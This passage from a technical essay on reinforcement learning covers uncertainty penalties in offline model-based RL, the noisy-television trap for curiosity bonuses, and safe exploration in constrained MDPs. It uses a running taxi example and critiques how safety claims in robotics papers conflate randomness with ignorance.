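Yu and colleagues' own experiments support both sides. They compared versions of MOPO on two standard datasets and on two tasks that required new behaviour. In one of the new tasks, a half-cheetah had to jump, but its data came from policies trained only to run. The best episode in that data would have earned 1,809 on the jumping task. In the other, a four-legged "ant" had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, using data from running straight ahead. The table gives average returns with standard deviations over six training runs.

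| Penalty | Half-cheetah, mixed data | Walker, mixed data | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Distance of members from their average | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |

Removing the penalty did not change the average score on the half-cheetah's mixed data, which included behaviour from many stages of training. On the new tasks, the average score collapsed without the penalty. The huge spread in scores on the jumping task suggests that some runs succeeded while others failed badly. An unpenalised method can avoid this collapse, since MBPO, on which MOPO is based, averaged 2,971 on the same task.

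A penalty doesn't make states far from the data safe to enter. When Yu and colleagues required the ant to turn by 60 degrees, MOPO's return fell to 841, less than half that of the best recorded run. At 90 degrees, it was −503.

Kidambi and colleagues also found that, without a penalty, their model-based agent at first matched established offline methods, but in three of four environments its performance could drop quickly after a few hundred updates. MOReL improved much more steadily. Stability matters in offline learning because the designer can't test each version of a policy and stop at the best one.

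The MOReL paper also proves that its method is close to the best possible in the worst case. The proof constructs environments where the best policy needs actions missing from the data, so every offline method must lose some return. This is a strong argument for pessimism if the designer fears the worst environment consistent with the data, but a weaker one if the designer has good reason to think such environments are rare.

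Some researchers accept pessimism but distrust estimates of model uncertainty. COMBO avoids those estimates and instead lowers the learned values of unfamiliar actions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical way to penalise a model's predictions and describes a hybrid in which an uncertainty estimate determines which values to lower. CQL lowers values without using a dynamics model. On a robot-hand task with expert data, CQL scored 107.0 and Lu and colleagues' tuned penalty scored 50.6. An accurate model may be too hard to learn from data that cover only a narrow range of behaviour.

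A Bayesian agent can drop the penalty if it keeps learning after training. Suppose a recorded road always takes 20 minutes, and an unrecorded one either always takes 10 or always takes 40, with equal probability. A pessimistic taxi avoids the unrecorded road. So does a taxi that uses the average model and can't adapt, because the expected time on that road is 25 minutes. But a taxi that will make ten trips can try the unrecorded road once and keep using it only if it is fast. This reduces the expected total from 200 minutes to 160, and adds at most 20 minutes if the road is slow.

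An agent could learn to adapt like this by training in a Bayes-adaptive MDP built from the fixed data. The policy would need a memory, and each simulated run would have to use one sampled model throughout, so that early observations help predict later ones. MOPO picks an ensemble member at random for each step, and 1R2R keeps its posterior fixed, so neither trains the agent to find out which model is right. Runs of five steps may also be too short for the agent to benefit from what it learns.

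Adaptation is a good substitute for pessimism when the agent can recover from a mistake. If the unrecorded road might destroy the taxi, the agent may have no later trip on which to use what it learned. It then needs to account for its worst runs as well as its average.

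## Curiosity and the noisy television

An agent that applies CVaR to a point-estimate model ignores what it doesn't know. Agents designed to explore can make the opposite mistake and treat randomness as ignorance. Designers use such agents where rewards are rare. If a taxi earned a reward only on reaching one distant address, it could drive at random for a very long time without finding it. Designers therefore add a bonus for visiting places the agent does not yet understand:

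total reward = reward from the environment + β × bonus

A common curiosity bonus is prediction error, the squared difference between the observation an agent predicts and the one it then receives. Large errors often mean that the agent has little experience of a place. But a television showing random images also causes large errors, and watching it longer doesn't reduce them, so the agent can collect its bonus forever by staying in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy television problem. Charpentier and colleagues add that very random regions may be dangerous as well as uninformative, so the bonus can attract a risk-averse agent to places it should avoid.

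### Why the error does not fall

Let Y be the next observation, with mean μ and variance σ², and let f̂ be the prediction the agent has learned from earlier data. The error has three parts:

Y − f̂ = (Y − μ) + (μ − E[f̂]) + (E[f̂] − f̂)

The cross terms average to zero when the error is squared, because the new noise is independent of the earlier data. This leaves:

E[(Y − f̂)²] = σ² + (E[f̂] − μ)² + Var(f̂)

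The noise variance σ² is aleatoric and stays the same however much data the agent collects. More data reduces the estimation variance Var(f̂), and also the squared bias if the model class contains the truth. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) argues that a curious agent should look for high estimation variance, but the agent observes only the total error.

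Suppose the agent predicts the brightness of two pixels, one on a random screen and one in a corridor. Both average 10 units above the agent's initial guess. The corridor pixel never changes, while the screen pixel varies with a standard deviation of 10 units. For each pixel, the agent predicts the average of its past observations, counting its initial guess as one observation.

| Place and visits | Noise | Squared bias | Estimation variance | Expected bonus |
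|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Screen, 10 | 100 | 0.83 | 8.26 | 109.1 |
| Screen, 1,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 100.1 |
| Corridor, 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Corridor, 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Corridor, 1,000 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |

After 10 visits to each, the screen's bonus is about 130 times the corridor's. Even after 1,000 visits, the screen's bonus is as large as that of a corridor the agent has never entered.

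A better model of the noise may not help. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that if the bonus is the negative log-probability of what happened, even an agent with a perfect model earns an average bonus equal to the entropy of the outcome. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trains a model that can represent several possible next states, and reports better exploration than several earlier methods. But its bonus is an upper bound on the same negative log-probability, so the average bonus can't fall below the entropy either.

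### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. Noise caused no visible trouble in the games, so they built a test for it in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a single point for reaching the goal. Agents trained only on that reward never found the goal, while agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

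The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The researchers plotted the slowdown but gave no number for it.

The television slowed learning with both versions of the curiosity bonus tested. One version used inverse dynamics features, which a network learns by predicting which action the agent took between two observations. These features can leave out noise that the agent doesn't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. But the agent changes the channel itself, so a new image on the screen helps the network predict the action, which can lead it to include the image in its features.

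Agents can also get trapped by unpredictable events in environments without a television. In the Atari game Bank Heist, Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent with inverse dynamics features kept leaving and re-entering a maze, because the banks moved at random each time. It also kept dropping dynamite, whose explosions it couldn't predict. The agent's score was a misleading measure of exploration, because it rose while the agent explored less of the maze.

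Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, found a similar trap in a chain of rooms where the agent sees only what is in front of it. Turning reveals things that were not in the previous view, so the bonus kept rewarding turns. With six rooms, the agent did hardly any better than one without a bonus.

### Predicting a random network

One remedy is to give the agent something to predict that contains no noise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use a fixed network f with random weights, which turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the bonus:

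bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The same observation always produces the same numbers, so σ² is zero. The designer can also make f̂ flexible enough to match f, so most of the remaining error comes from training on few similar observations.

The method worked well on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rewards hundreds of steps apart. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Burda and colleagues believe theirs was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

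But random network distillation removes noise only from the target, so the observations can still be random. A television with an endless supply of new images keeps showing the agent things it has never seen. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents an action that replaced the next game frame with a photograph, which trapped those using random network distillation in Super Mario and Space Invaders. The bonus can also fade too soon. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) warns that it disappears over time as the second network learns to generalise.

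Burda and colleagues also let the agent count bonuses it could earn after a "game over". They argued that an agent which expected no bonuses after a failed manoeuvre would be too risk-averse, and agents found more rooms when they counted these later bonuses. This makes sense in a simulator, where a failed agent loses only the time needed to start again, but a taxi destroyed in a crash earns no later bonuses.

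### Disagreement and noise subtraction

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) reward the agent for the variance between the predictions of five models. All five eventually learn to predict the average of a random screen, so their disagreement disappears even though each still makes large errors. If the models in the pixel example had independent data, their disagreement about the screen would be about 8.3 after 10 visits and 0.1 after 1,000.

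They tested this on handwritten digits, where a 0 was always followed by another 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher after a 1, but disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases. In a maze modelled on the one with the television, the disagreement bonus worked about as well as prediction error when the television was absent and better when it was present.

Noise can still attract the agent for a long time, because disagreement falls roughly as σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of visits. Disagreement drops below 1 after about 100 visits if σ is 10, and after about 10,000 if σ is 100. As in any ensemble, disagreement also doesn't measure errors that the models share.

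Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the prediction error but subtract an estimate of the noise. Their network predicts both the next observation and its variance σ̂²:

bonus = (Y − f̂)² − η σ̂²

With η = 1 and a perfect noise estimate, the screen's expected bonus is 9.1 after 10 visits and 0.1 after 1,000. In mazes of four and six rooms, one action filled about half of the agent's view with noise. This barely affected the method, but an agent with a plain prediction-error bonus visited far fewer places.

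This method works only if the noise estimate is accurate. If the network estimates the screen's variance at 90 instead of 100, the agent keeps receiving a bonus of about 10 on every visit. The network can also misclassify something learnable as noise. If it assigns the corridor a variance of 100 before learning its brightness, the bonus for the corridor is zero and the agent has no reason to explore it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their noise estimates may be unreliable far from the training data, where an exploring agent is meant to go.

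### Rewarding improvement

As Blad and colleagues recount, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent should be rewarded for learning progress, meaning a reduction in its prediction error. A random screen offers little learning progress because the error soon stops falling.

Learning progress is hard to measure in heavy noise. If the screen's noise is normally distributed, single squared errors have a standard deviation of about 140. An agent that compared its average squared error before and after some training would need about 40,000 observations in each average to reduce the standard error of the difference to 1.

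In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to predict how large the model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is the predicted old error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. In the digit test, the bonus for both kinds of transition reached zero after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method. Hou and colleagues prove that their bonus tracks how much the model has learned, but the proof assumes normally distributed noise with constant variance. They concede that the analysis is difficult without this assumption.

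They also tested noise that the agent could switch on. In a task where a car explores a valley, they added a control that froze the car and returned a random observation whenever the agent set it above zero. The table shows the share of 100 regions that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
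| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Every method lost coverage, partly because a frozen car can't explore no matter what the bonus rewards. Learning progress lost the least, but it covered much less than ensemble disagreement when there was no noise. Its six-point lead with noise is small compared with its own margin of error of about 15 points. The collapse of inverse dynamics features is much clearer evidence that a method can fail when the agent controls the noise.

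Blad and colleagues measure progress from changes in the network's weights. Their bonus is high when an observation would push the weights strongly along the directions of their recent movement, whether forwards or backwards. Random images push the weights in inconsistent directions, so their effects cancel out over time. With this bonus, the agent solved the six-room task that an agent rewarded for prediction error had failed to solve.

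One argument for this approach is that a network's error can stay level for a long time and then drop suddenly, so a bonus based on falling error would miss learning that happens before the drop. But their experiments did not test this. They also note that the bonus can't distinguish useful learning from memorisation.

### Replaying noisy experience

Many reinforcement learning agents store their past steps and train on them repeatedly. Prioritised experience replay favours steps with a large temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the return the agent predicted and the sum of the reward it received and its estimate for the next state. When a reward is random, this gap stays large even after the agent has learned the average, so the agent trains on noisy steps too often.

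Carrasco-Davis and colleagues instead prioritise steps by how much the agent can learn from them. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about an average has variance E, and single outcomes vary around that average with variance A. One more observation reduces the uncertainty from E to EA/(E + A). If both are normally distributed, entropy falls by:

priority = ½ ln(1 + E/A)

Suppose two roads both have E = 4, but journey times are steady on one (A = 1) and erratic on the other (A = 100). Their priorities are 0.80 and 0.02, so the agent replays trips on the steady road about 41 times as often as trips on the erratic one. If it chose trips in proportion to the temporal-difference error, it would replay those on the erratic road about 4.6 times as often as those on the steady one.

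In practice the agent has to estimate E, which Carrasco-Davis and colleagues do by adding the ensemble's disagreement to the squared gap between its average prediction and the observed target. The gap reveals errors that all the members share, but it also reintroduces some noise, because the target depends on a single random outcome. Dividing by A stops this noise from giving more erratic steps a higher priority.

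In a test with five options with equal average rewards but different amounts of noise, the new rule gave more accurate estimates than ordinary prioritised replay. Across 57 Atari games, it had a higher median score than the older methods, including ensembles with ordinary priorities, but it did worse on some games, such as Breakout.

The rule measures what the agent can learn about an average, which suits these agents because they maximise expected return. An agent that optimises CVaR also has to learn how bad the worst outcomes are, and on an erratic road that takes more data than learning the average. Replaying erratic trips less often could therefore leave such an agent with a poor estimate of the worst outcomes.

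## Exploring optimistically while keeping constraints pessimistically

A curiosity bonus sends an agent to the places it understands least, which may also be the most dangerous. If caution about the unknown keeps it away, it never finds out whether they are dangerous. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues note that exploration risks are the only kind that experience can eliminate, so an agent that refuses all of them remains as uncertain as it was at the start.

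Malekzadeh and colleagues argue that an agent that explores optimistically, guided only by epistemic uncertainty, takes too much risk because it can't recognise places where outcomes are very random.

Applying both optimism and pessimism to the same number doesn't help, because they cancel out. Suppose the taxi estimates a road's return at −25, with a standard deviation of 10. If it adds two standard deviations as a bonus for exploring and subtracts two as a penalty for danger, the estimate is back at −25. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* similarly objects that a 2022 method by Dong and colleagues compromises the robustness of a worst-case objective by adding an optimistic bonus to it.

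The agent can avoid this by treating reward and harm as separate quantities, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent solves:

maximise over π: E[G | π], subject to E[C | π] ≤ d

Here d is the budget and C is the total cost of one episode, a run of fixed length after which the agent starts again. The agent can then be optimistic about G and pessimistic about C.

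### Optimism about cost, pessimism about reward

Suppose the damage from a taxi trip is scored from 0 for none to 1 for a wrecked taxi, and the limit is 0.10. A real operator would set it much lower. One known route has an average damage score of 0.05 and a return of −25. The taxi has never driven a second route, which could return anything from −60 to −12.

A taxi that is pessimistic about reward scores the second route at −60 and stays on the first. It collects no data about the second route, so the score never changes, even if that route always takes 12 minutes.

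Optimism about cost causes the opposite problem. After n trips on a route, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent confidence interval that extends this far on either side of the average cost observed:

w(n) = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) ≈ 1.36/√n

Suppose the new route costs 0.20 on average, and the taxi's estimate is accurate. If the taxi uses the lower end of the interval, it takes the new route on every trip until that lower end passes 0.10, after about 184 trips. It then has to alternate between the two routes, but still takes the new one too often. From that point, each trip on the new route adds w(n) to the total overspend, so the total grows roughly as √n. It reaches about 67 after 1,000 trips on the new route and about 253 after 10,000.

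In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) analysed OptCMDP, an algorithm that is optimistic about rewards, costs and transitions. Optimism about costs keeps the best policy among the permitted ones in every episode, and the agent needs no safe policy to start from. They proved that over K episodes, both the lost reward and the total constraint violation grow at most roughly as √K. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, which may be good enough if the cost measures fuel use but not if it counts wrecked taxis.

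The way overspending is totalled also matters. Efroni and colleagues count only the episodes that exceed the budget when they analyse OptCMDP. For two algorithms that need less computation and put an adjustable weight on cost, they could bound only the signed total, in which episodes under budget offset those over it. If a taxi with a budget of 0.10 alternated between policies with expected costs of 0 and 0.20, its signed total would be zero, although half its policies had an expected cost of twice the budget.

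### Starting from a safe baseline

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't guarantee that its first action is safe. The designer therefore usually supplies a baseline, a policy whose expected cost c₀ is below the budget d. The baseline may be slow or unprofitable, but the gap between c₀ and d gives the agent some room to experiment.

In the example the gap is 0.05. Before its first trip on the new route, the taxi has to assume that the trip could cost 1. If it takes the new route with probability p, its expected cost is at most:

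0.05 × (1 − p) + 1 × p

This stays within 0.10 if p is at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 per cent. The taxi can therefore take the new route about once in 19 trips.

As data accumulate, the upper end of the interval falls and p can rise. Suppose the new route's average cost stays at 0.06. The taxi can use it on every trip once 0.06 + w(n) is no more than 0.10, which takes about 1,150 trips on that route. With p fixed at 5.3 per cent, the taxi would need almost 22,000 trips in total to make 1,150 on the new route. If p rises as the interval narrows, it would need about 2,050.

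These figures are slightly too favourable, because a 95 per cent interval is no longer 95 per cent reliable if the taxi checks it after every trip. If the taxi checks 10,000 times and divides the 5 per cent chance of error equally among the checks, it needs about 4,000 trips on the new route. But Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance. If each trip has a cost of either 0 or 1, an exact binomial interval for a single check needs only about a fifth of the 1,150 trips.

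The taxi also needs a reason to use this room. Suppose the new route is 13 minutes faster, but the taxi may take it only once in 19 trips. Optimism requires this restricted plan to look at least as good as taking the new route every time. The agent must therefore add a bonus b to the new route's return, large enough that:

(13 + b)/19 ≥ 13

The bonus has to be at least 234 minutes, 18 times the real advantage. If the baseline's cost were closer to the budget, the taxi could try the new route even less often and would need a larger bonus.

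### OptPess-LP

The same argument works for problems with many states. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, used it to prove that an agent can learn without ever exceeding its budget. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from counts. An action that the agent has taken n times in a given state, at a given step of the episode, gets a confidence radius of:

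β = √(Z/n)

The term Z grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes and the size of the problem. The algorithm then adjusts both estimates:

optimistic reward = estimated reward + a × β

pessimistic cost = estimated cost + (1 + H × S) × β

H is the number of steps in an episode and S is the number of states. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. H × S covers errors in the S transition probabilities, each of which could lead to further costs of up to H. The multiplier a contains a term divided by d − c₀, for the same reason that the taxi needed such a large bonus.

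In each episode, the agent computes the baseline's pessimistic cost. If this is at least halfway from c₀ to d, the agent follows the baseline and collects more data. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

Dynamic programming can't make this choice, because whether an action is affordable depends on what the policy spends elsewhere. The best policy may also have to be random. If two routes cost 0.05 and 0.20, the fastest plan within a budget of 0.10 might be to take the expensive one on a third of trips. The algorithm therefore uses a linear program. Its variables q_h(s, a) are the probabilities that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h:

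maximise Σ q_h(s, a) × reward, subject to Σ q_h(s, a) × cost ≤ d

Further constraints require the probability of being in each state to equal the probability of arriving there from the previous step. The agent recovers the policy by dividing each q_h(s, a) by the total over all actions in state s.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent uses has a true expected cost within the budget. With A actions per state, the reward it loses over K episodes grows at most roughly as:

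H³ √(S³ A K) / (d − c₀)

The theorem requires a finite number of states, noise that rarely takes extreme values, and a baseline that really is safe. If the baseline's cost is 0.12 instead of 0.05, the taxi exceeds its budget from the first trip.

Liu and colleagues also designed a method for agents that don't have a safe policy but know that one exists and know its cost. Their bound on the total amount by which the method exceeds the budget doesn't grow with the number of episodes. But this total is signed, so later episodes under budget can offset earlier ones over it. The bound can also be very large. The method tightens the budget by a safety margin that shrinks over time, and the proof relies on the margin falling to half of d − c₀. This takes about 36 million episodes with three states, two actions, six steps, d = 3, c₀ = 0.6 and δ = 0.05.

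### DOPE

OptPess-LP is safe but can be very slow. When Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented it in *DOPE*, it followed the baseline for long periods because the penalty on cost discouraged exploration so strongly. Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the reward bonus and the pessimistic cost, but adds a second kind of optimism by choosing the most favourable transition probabilities within its confidence set.

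Choosing favourable transitions could lead DOPE to underestimate the cost of a dangerous policy. DOPE prevents this by adding a cost penalty at least as large as the largest possible difference between the policy's cost under the chosen transitions and its cost under the true ones. Any policy that stays within the budget with the penalty included therefore also stays within it in the real environment.

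With probability at least 1 − 5δ, DOPE never uses a policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget. Its upper bound on lost reward is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states, so the factor is ten for a problem with 100 states.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Transitions | Safe baseline | Overspend over K episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Optimistic | Optimistic | Optimistic | Not needed | At most of order √K |
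| OptPess-LP | Optimistic, with a large bonus | Pessimistic | Estimated | Needed | None |
| DOPE | Optimistic, with a large bonus | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Needed | None |

Bura and colleagues compared the three in two small simulations, with 20 runs each. One had three states arranged in a circle. In the other, a device played media from a buffer of up to 20 packets. A fast connection delivered a packet 90 per cent of the time and a slow one 10 per cent. The agent had to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast connection for at most half the ten steps. The baselines in both simulations used only a fifth of the budget.

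OptCMDP exceeded the budget substantially in both simulations, while DOPE and OptPess-LP never did. On the media task, OptCMDP learned fastest because safety didn't restrict its exploration. DOPE lost reward at a steady rate at first and then more slowly, while OptPess-LP's losses were still steady when the simulation ended. Less cautious baselines reduced DOPE's losses only slightly.

These results are good evidence that DOPE is more practical than OptPess-LP, but weaker evidence that the second kind of optimism is the reason. Each algorithm used its own confidence intervals, and DOPE's are much narrower when transitions are predictable. OptPess-LP's formula keeps the agent on the baseline for about 220,000 episodes, while DOPE's condition for leaving the baseline is met after about 7,000. These figures assume a problem with the dimensions of the three-state task, a million planned episodes,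 δ = 0.05 and a baseline that always follows the same path.

### Continuous control

All three algorithms keep a separate count for every state and action. A robot whose speed and position can take any value may never be in exactly the same state twice, so it has to assume that similar actions have similar results.

Suppose a vehicle's expected cost changes by at most 0.02 for each extra kilometre per hour. If its cost at 30 km/h is at most 0.05 and the budget is 0.10, it can safely try speeds up to 32.5 km/h. If trips at that speed show that the cost is at most 0.06, it can try 34.5 km/h. The safe range grows outwards from the baseline, but the vehicle can't jump over a dangerous range to reach a safe one beyond it. The assumption of gradual change can fail, for example at the speed where the tyres lose their grip.

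SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, searches for the best setting of a system in this way. It starts from a few safe settings and models the unknown function with a Gaussian process, which gives a confidence interval for settings the agent hasn't tried. It then tries only settings that are safe according to its confidence bounds and its assumption about how smooth the function is.

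*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends the combination of optimism and pessimism to agents that control a system over many steps. It learns a probabilistic model of the system, then plans optimistically about the unknown dynamics and pessimistically about the safety constraints. Under regularity assumptions on the dynamics and constraints, it stays safe while learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time.

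As and colleagues also built a practical version that can learn from images. They report that it stayed safe during learning and achieved state-of-the-art results on difficult exploration tasks in standard safety benchmarks. The theory requires a well-calibrated model, one whose confidence intervals contain the truth as often as they should, which is hard to achieve with neural networks.

### Optimism about a risk-averse objective

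Many agents that optimise CVaR explore by taking random actions, which wastes trials and can be dangerous. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019), Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues instead made the agent optimistic about actions it has seldom tried, while keeping it averse to randomness it has already observed.

Let F(x) be the estimated probability that an action's return is x or worse, and n the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. For every x below the highest possible return, the agent replaces F(x) with:

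max(F(x) − c/√n, 0)

This moves a probability of c/√n from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. For the taxi's route through the city centre, the CVaR at α = 0.2 is −47.5 before the shift. With c = 1 and 100 trips, the shift is 0.1, which removes the 60-minute journey and raises the CVaR to −27.5. After 10,000 trips, the shift is 0.01 and the CVaR is −45.5. After a single trip, the shift is 1, so the route gets the best possible score at every α.

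The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an estimated distribution can lie from the true one, justifies the form of the shift. Keramati and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and a finite number of states, a large enough c makes the estimated CVaR at least as high as the true one with high probability. They don't prove this for an agent that changes its policy as it learns.

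The method was tested at α = 0.25. In one task, an agent decides at each of 25 stages whether to replace a machine. Replacing it costs about 23 at the start and 10 at the end. Never replacing it costs only 8 on average, but with much more variation. The best policy for CVaR is to wait until the last stage and then replace it. An agent that acted at random would reach that stage about once in 17 million episodes, but the optimistic agent quickly learned the best policy. The optimistic agent also learned faster than agents with random exploration in a simulation of HIV treatment.

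In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the researchers tuned the methods on one virtual patient and tested them on three others. The table gives the share of learning episodes in which blood glucose became dangerously high or low.

| Patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% ± 3.6 | 4.2% ± 2.3 |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.6 |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 1.7% ± 0.6 |

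Optimism roughly halved the number of dangerous episodes, apparently because the agent found a good policy sooner. Random insulin doses may also have caused some of the harm in the comparison group. Keramati and colleagues say this isn't safe exploration, since nothing limits the harm the agent does while learning. They recommend the method where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. It would be a poor choice for a real patient because the agent assumes the best about every untried dose.

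### What a limit on expected cost allows

OptPess-LP and DOPE limit harm during learning, but they limit only the expected harm of each episode's policy. Like the percentile criterion, they guard against uncertainty about the environment but are risk-neutral about the randomness within it. A policy that causes damage of 0.10 on every trip and one that wrecks the taxi on one trip in ten both meet a budget of 0.10.

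The limit also permits very dangerous experiments if they are rare. Suppose the new route always wrecks the taxi. Taking it with probability 5.3 per cent keeps the expected cost at 0.10, so the first attempt is within the limit. Under the theory's assumptions, the next episode still starts with a working taxi.

A designer could instead limit the CVaR of the cost, whose tail consists of the trips with the highest cost. If a trip has a cost of 1 when it ends in a wreck and 0 otherwise, limiting the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of trips to 0.10 allows at most one wreck in 200 trips. The old baseline, with an expected cost of 0.05, would exceed this limit. Even with a baseline that wrecked the taxi only once in 400 trips, the agent could at first try the new route only about once in 400 trips, instead of once in 19.

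## How safety claims confuse the two

A taxi can keep its expected damage within budget and still exceed a limit on the CVaR of the damage, so calling it safe means little without specifying which limit it meets. It can also be unclear whether a safety claim covers randomness, ignorance or both. Recent papers on driving and robotics contain several versions of this confusion, sometimes in descriptions of methods that work well.

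### A tail taken from one estimated model

*RAMAC* (2025) trains a policy on a fixed dataset. A network predicts the return distribution of each action, and the policy learns to raise the CVaR of that prediction. *RAMAC* justifies this by saying that CVaR improves behaviour in the worst fraction α of runs, which is crucial where safety matters. However, the worst runs the network predicts may not include the worst that can happen.

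A danger that the data don't show can be missing from the predicted tail, as with the hazard cells that had no recorded crash. RAMAC also keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, which reduces the danger from untried actions. That wouldn't help a hospital whose doctors had prescribed a risky drug but whose records happened to contain no severe reactions to it, because prescribing the drug would be part of the recorded behaviour.

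Computing risk from a learned return distribution is a common design. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) lists three earlier offline methods that do this: ORAAC, CODAC and MQN. The problem with it is also well known. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* points out that even distributional methods don't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and adapts UA-DQN to separate them in a proof of concept for critical care. Löhr and colleagues warn that risk-averse methods may fail where epistemic uncertainty is highest.

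### A noise estimate used as an alarm

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a four-legged robot to climb and jump using a depth camera. If the image becomes unreliable, the robot should ignore it and rely on the sensors in its joints and body. A network predicts terrain features from the image, and for each feature z it outputs an estimate ẑ and a log-variance ℓ. It learns by minimising:

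½ [(z − ẑ)² e^(−ℓ) + ℓ]

This loss is smallest when ℓ equals the logarithm of the average squared error on similar training images. Wang and colleagues call ℓ a proxy for "epistemic unreliability", but it can be high in familiar situations. For example, the training terrains included gaps, yet ℓ rises while the robot is in the air over a gap because the edge leaves the camera's view. The loss does not determine ℓ for kinds of images that never appeared in training, so ℓ could be either high or low for them.

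The robot's alarm relies on a separate output as well as ℓ. Wang and colleagues trained this output to switch off vision, using images labelled as clean or corrupted. It also rejected two kinds of corruption absent from training, stripes and reflection-like ellipses. This is some evidence that the alarm generalises, though only to other faults in the image.

In simulation with badly corrupted images, the robot crossed the terrain in 95 to 100 per cent of episodes, depending on the terrain. Without the variance estimate and the switch, it succeeded in 73 to 96 per cent. It never succeeded when the policy it learned from had always had terrain information during training, so training that policy without the information contributed more to the robot's success than the uncertainty estimate did.

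*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* makes a stronger claim, that the variance of its ensemble is guaranteed to reveal any change in the dynamics. The printed proof derives an upper limit on how much such a change can alter action values, then uses it as a lower limit. Some changes may not alter the values at all. For example, doubling both a robot's mass and its motor strength can leave its motion and returns unchanged. Even if the correct values do change, the ensemble's members might all keep predicting the old ones, so the variance would stay low.

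### Caution about ignorance called risk awareness

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiDrive*, describe a "risk-aware" framework for learning to drive from fixed data. One part improves perception by strengthening the signals from nearby threats. Another ranks candidate actions with an ensemble, as one of several measures against overestimating the value of actions outside the data, which is caution about ignorance. Neither purpose requires the car to accept a lower average return to avoid bad luck.

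The reward subtracts 100 for a collision, but a large penalty doesn't make an agent risk-averse either. An agent that maximises average return will accept a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 in exchange for any gain above 1. In the densest simulated traffic, the car completed 85 per cent of drives, which was the best result among the methods compared but a weak basis for calling the framework safe.

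Li and colleagues do use CVaR in their controller for junctions without signals. Their agent maximises the average of its ensemble members' CVaRs, so CVaRs of −10 and −50 count the same as two of −30. The members' disagreement affects only a separate safety filter, which becomes stricter as the total of both uncertainties rises. Combining them may be sensible for a filter that has to act at once but, as with the fair and crooked dice, an engineer can't tell from the total whether more data would help. As in UA-DQN, the members also learn from shared targets, which hides much of their disagreement about later steps.

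### What a guarantee covers

Li and colleagues' filter is a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. If the margin may shrink by at most 10 per cent per step, a gap of 20 metres must still be at least 18 metres after one step and 16.2 after two, so it never reaches zero. Li and colleagues describe the result as "maintaining safety guarantees", but the calculation depends on a model of how the vehicles move, which they correct with a learned predictor. If another driver does something that the corrected model doesn't predict, the gap can close. Li and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation.

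Guarantees that hold "with high probability" need similar care, because the probability can refer to several things.

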